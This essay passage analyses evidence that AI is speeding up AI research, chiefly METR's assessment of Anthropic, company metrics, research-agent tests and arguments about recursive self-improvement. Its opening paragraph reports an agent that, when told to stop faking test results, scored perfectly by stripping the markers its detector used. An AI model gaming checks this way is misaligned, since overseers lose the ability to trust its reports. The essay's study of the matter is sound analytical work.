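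That last result is a small piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis, the link between ability and design ability that Good's argument depends on, but it holds only within narrow limits. The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, and the system could not retrain it. The tests were also coding tasks, so an agent that got better at them got better at rewriting agents almost by definition. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A loop of this kind also improves whatever the test measures, which isn't always what its designers wanted. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from inventing the results of tests they had never run, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

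### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders have had little means of measuring how much AI assistance speeds up a whole company, so Anthropic invited METR, which produced the time-horizon measurements, to examine its internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

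The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, records of the computing used in training, data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

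This estimate draws heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one way of doing the calculation. Other choices give quite different answers:

| Data and method | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
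|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR saw three of Anthropic's unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. A jump would be much weaker evidence for a feedback loop than a faster rate of progress, since one good idea can produce a jump. A single jump no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are included,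 but the evidence for a faster rate then depends on a handful of models that nobody outside the company can test.

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Catching up might also explain part of the difference, and like METR's two explanations, it requires no help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score in the whole industry had risen steadily since September 2024, and a company that starts behind has to improve faster than the leaders to draw level.

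### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

The 80 per cent is a share of the extra speed, not of the research. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9 while other causes supply 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because the comparison leaves out the help Anthropic's researchers already got from AI assistants during the earlier period.

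AI progress has accelerated before, apparently for another reason. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can thus double the pace of progress even if people invent it without AI's help. METR cannot rule out another such change at Anthropic from the timing alone, so it had to rely on interviews and internal documents to judge the cause.

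The result surprised people who had thought about the question beforehand. METR's researchers had reasoned that a clear acceleration would be hard to achieve without remarkable growth in some other input, because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on ever more computing. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

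Nearly all of this counts as assistance on the scale. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised the finding by saying that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

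### A twelvefold gain and a twofold gain

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, about twice the gain they had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

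Amdahl's law shows how much more employees' productivity can rise than the company's overall pace. Suppose the employees are right, and AI explains all of the 1.9-fold pace. Then about 48 per cent of the work must have stayed at its old speed while the rest went 12 times as fast. If that share stayed the same, little further speed-up would be possible, which would count against an explosion. The company would have reached a factor of 1.76 when its employees were 6 times as productive, and even infinitely productive employees would only bring it to 2.07.

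If employees exaggerate, the pace has more room to rise. With a true gain of 4, the slow share is 37 per cent and the limit is 2.7. In either case, the pace can rise much beyond the limit only if AI starts to take over some of the slow work or makes it unnecessary. Deciding which experiments should get a month of the company's computing time is an example of such work. The signs of autonomous research that METR mentions therefore matter more for the future of the loop than any further rise in the gain that employees report on Slack.

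METR looked directly for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Its question was whether progress would continue, which is a weaker condition than continued acceleration.

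### Tasks with checkable answers

Anthropic's index is biased because it consists mainly of tasks that a program or another model can mark. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

The strongest objection to the study is that its index depends on which tasks it includes. Developers both train and measure their models on problems with checkable answers. If progress on these problems doubled while progress on everything else stayed the same, an index made up entirely of checkable tasks would show a factor of 2, and one that weighted both kinds equally would show 1.5. The index could also rise quickly without any improvement in the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking in research agents.

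The acceleration can be real even if the objection holds. Much of AI design is itself checkable work, so a model that gets better at such tasks also gets better at helping to build the next model. METR also found that growth in the index had sometimes understated the growth in practical effects. The bias could therefore go either way, and nobody has a long and reliable enough measure of messy research tasks to settle the matter.

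### What Anthropic withheld

METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any information that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

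METR could still publish its general conclusions freely and say where they depended on undisclosed evidence. It says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. The conclusions call for caution because readers have to trust METR's judgement, and because METR does not claim that its judgement is the only reasonable reading of the data.

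Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company is pulling ahead. But its chief executive had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and a finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was awkward for him. An outside review is therefore much more credible than the company's word, even if the public cannot see all of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, goes through most of these limitations and still considers the central finding significant, which seems reasonable.

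### The companies' own measures

Anthropic published a different kind of measure in September 2026, in a post on the pace of AI development. It rated how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning the model does the work while people supervise. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, calculates that if the trend continues, Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

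That extrapolation relies heavily on a measure with only a short history. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the projects, and people would have finished these quickly anyway, the company has saved less than a quarter of its researchers' time. The share could also understate the gain, because models may do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

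In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities. On the scale, the milestone falls between component improvement and a whole project, and closer to component improvement than the name suggests. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agent's successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

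According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI also published figures in November on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI proposes it as a way to track the pace of the field. It is hard to inflate by training on particular tests, as long as the text is new to the model, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion. But it measures the models, not the research that produced them, so a faster fall in perplexity could come from better AI assistance, a clever idea or a larger budget.

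The companies' figures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's index tracks the pace of improvement, its ratings track who does the work, and OpenAI's milestone depends on what a system can do. METR's study is the only one of these designed to connect the amount of AI help with the pace of progress, the relationship that Good's argument is about.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to that connection. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the three conditions. The company must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its normal pace. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, for the reason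 the Slack polls illustrate.

People who had seen the same data disagreed about whether Anthropic had met these conditions in the summer. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the risk report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

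The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so it should matter little which side of the threshold the company was on in July. Anthropic's 10 November filing for its share sale is more informative. In it, the company stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, although it called that judgement uncertain.

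The filing implies that Anthropic expects progress to keep accelerating, because its policy makes that one of the conditions. This is a stronger claim than METR's estimate that the pace has doubled. It is also a forecast, and Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that the company would release its own analysis of the speed of its progress in the coming weeks. When Zinner wrote a week later, Anthropic had not announced its decision separately and had said only that further reports would follow. Companies have good reason to act on forecasts here, since benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, but outsiders cannot treat a forecast as evidence until they can see what it is based on.

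### Whole research projects

To design its successor, an AI has to carry a project from an open question to a sound conclusion. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the failure does not seem specific to one company's model.

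One strength of the design is that the agents had to decide what would count as an answer. Most tests of research agents instead use published problems, whose solutions a model may have seen, or replace the open question with a score. Another strength is that the judges knew the problem as well as anyone. They may also have been harder to please than ordinary reviewers, because people who have spent months on a question tend to have firm views on how to approach it.

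But two papers are a tiny sample. The chance that both projects fail depends on the agents' true rate of success as follows:

| True rate of success | Chance that both projects fail |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% |
| 1 in 5 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 25% |

The result therefore makes it unlikely that agents can do such work dependably, but it is consistent with a success rate of one project in five. That rate would be valuable to a company that can run thousands of projects, provided it can tell the good results from the bad. Human researchers' papers are often rejected too. NeurIPS, the conference mentioned earlier for its inconsistent reviews, rejects about three quarters of submissions, so two picked at random would both be rejected more than half the time.

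The agents lacked research judgement, not engineering skill, and this is more informative than how often they failed. It fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about their own work a few months later. Both findings place current systems below whole projects on the scale, except where people can measure a project's success with a score, as Anthropic did with its problem of weak models supervising strong ones. The models that METR saw in October were newer than those in this experiment, and nobody has published a comparable test of them.

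### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI systems can speed up the research that produces better ones, while this feedback loop still depends on people for most of its progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam estimated that, to sustain itself, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it was.

One simple way to picture such a number is as the share, *g*, of all current progress that exists only because of AI's help. The loop then multiplies what people would achieve alone by 1/(1 − *g*). A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to keep itself going has a *g* between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes progress 11 to 25 per cent faster. As *g* approaches 1, people's own contribution becomes negligible and the loop keeps itself going.

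METR's figures from two months later give a higher *g*. If AI supplies 0.72 of a total pace of 1.9, *g* is about 0.38, and the loop would have to be 2.6 times as strong to sustain itself. If the acceleration is 1.3, METR's lower figure, and AI's share is still 80 per cent, *g* is 0.18 and the loop would have to be more than 5 times as strong, which is within Naam's range. At METR's upper figure of 3, *g* is 0.53 and the loop would have to be less than 2 times as strong. METR's finding therefore moves the best estimate a long way towards a self-sustaining loop but doesn't rule out Naam's view.

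This picture overstates the loop in one respect, because it credits all of AI's help to earlier progress in AI, although part of that help comes from chips that the company bought. It may also understate the loop, because it treats *g* as fixed. The dispute is largely about whether AI's contribution grows as the models improve, that is, whether the returns to research, r, are greater than 1. METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, but nobody can work out how that speed will change from a single measurement.

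The next table shows how many years Anthropic would take to make different amounts of future progress if its pace is now 1.9 times the old one. Each amount is in years' worth of work at the old pace, and the table covers three assumptions about what happens to the pace from now on.

| What happens to the pace | 2 years' worth | 4 years' worth | 8 years' worth | 16 years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
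| It stays at 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| It rises by 0.9 with every two years' worth | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| It is 1.9 times as high after every two years' worth | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Chollet might accept the steady pace as the effect of a useful new tool. The rising pace gives exponential growth in the index. In the last row, the index would become infinite after about 1.6 years, although the time needed to train a model would slow the process long before then. All three start from the figure METR measured, and their dates for the first two years' worth of progress differ by only about three months. Because the starting pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, it would take at least another year of good data to tell them apart.

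thezvi reads the study as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, on what he calls a naive extrapolation. The label is apt. METR does see a significant risk of faster acceleration, since it found neither strong diminishing returns nor any obvious bottleneck. This is a good reason to prepare for the last row of the table, but it isn't evidence that the last row is the right one.

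### What is left of the claim that no mind designs a better one

As of 2026, no AI system has designed a more capable successor unaided, so Chollet's empirical claim that no single intelligence has designed one greater than itself holds for machines, as it did for people when he made it in 2017. AlphaEvolve made training slightly cheaper, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own tools but did not change its underlying model. At Anthropic, people still make the most important decisions.

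The claim has become much less useful, however. Chollet inferred from it that better artificial brains would not qualitatively change the pace of progress. If METR is right, Anthropic's models have made the company's research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, while making none of the most important contributions on their own. The loop did not require a machine that works alone, because people and models together design better models, which then help design the next ones. Each model in the series has helped to make one more capable than itself.

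Chollet's defenders can fairly describe this as civilisation at work, with AI as one more of its tools, as he predicted. But that description no longer gives a reason to expect steady progress. Chollet expected it because he thought friction grows as fast as the resources people put in, and at Anthropic the research itself now produces one of those resources. Friction could still grow fast enough to keep progress steady. The speed-up covers one company over one year, on tasks that machines can mark, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at the kind of work that may limit further gains.
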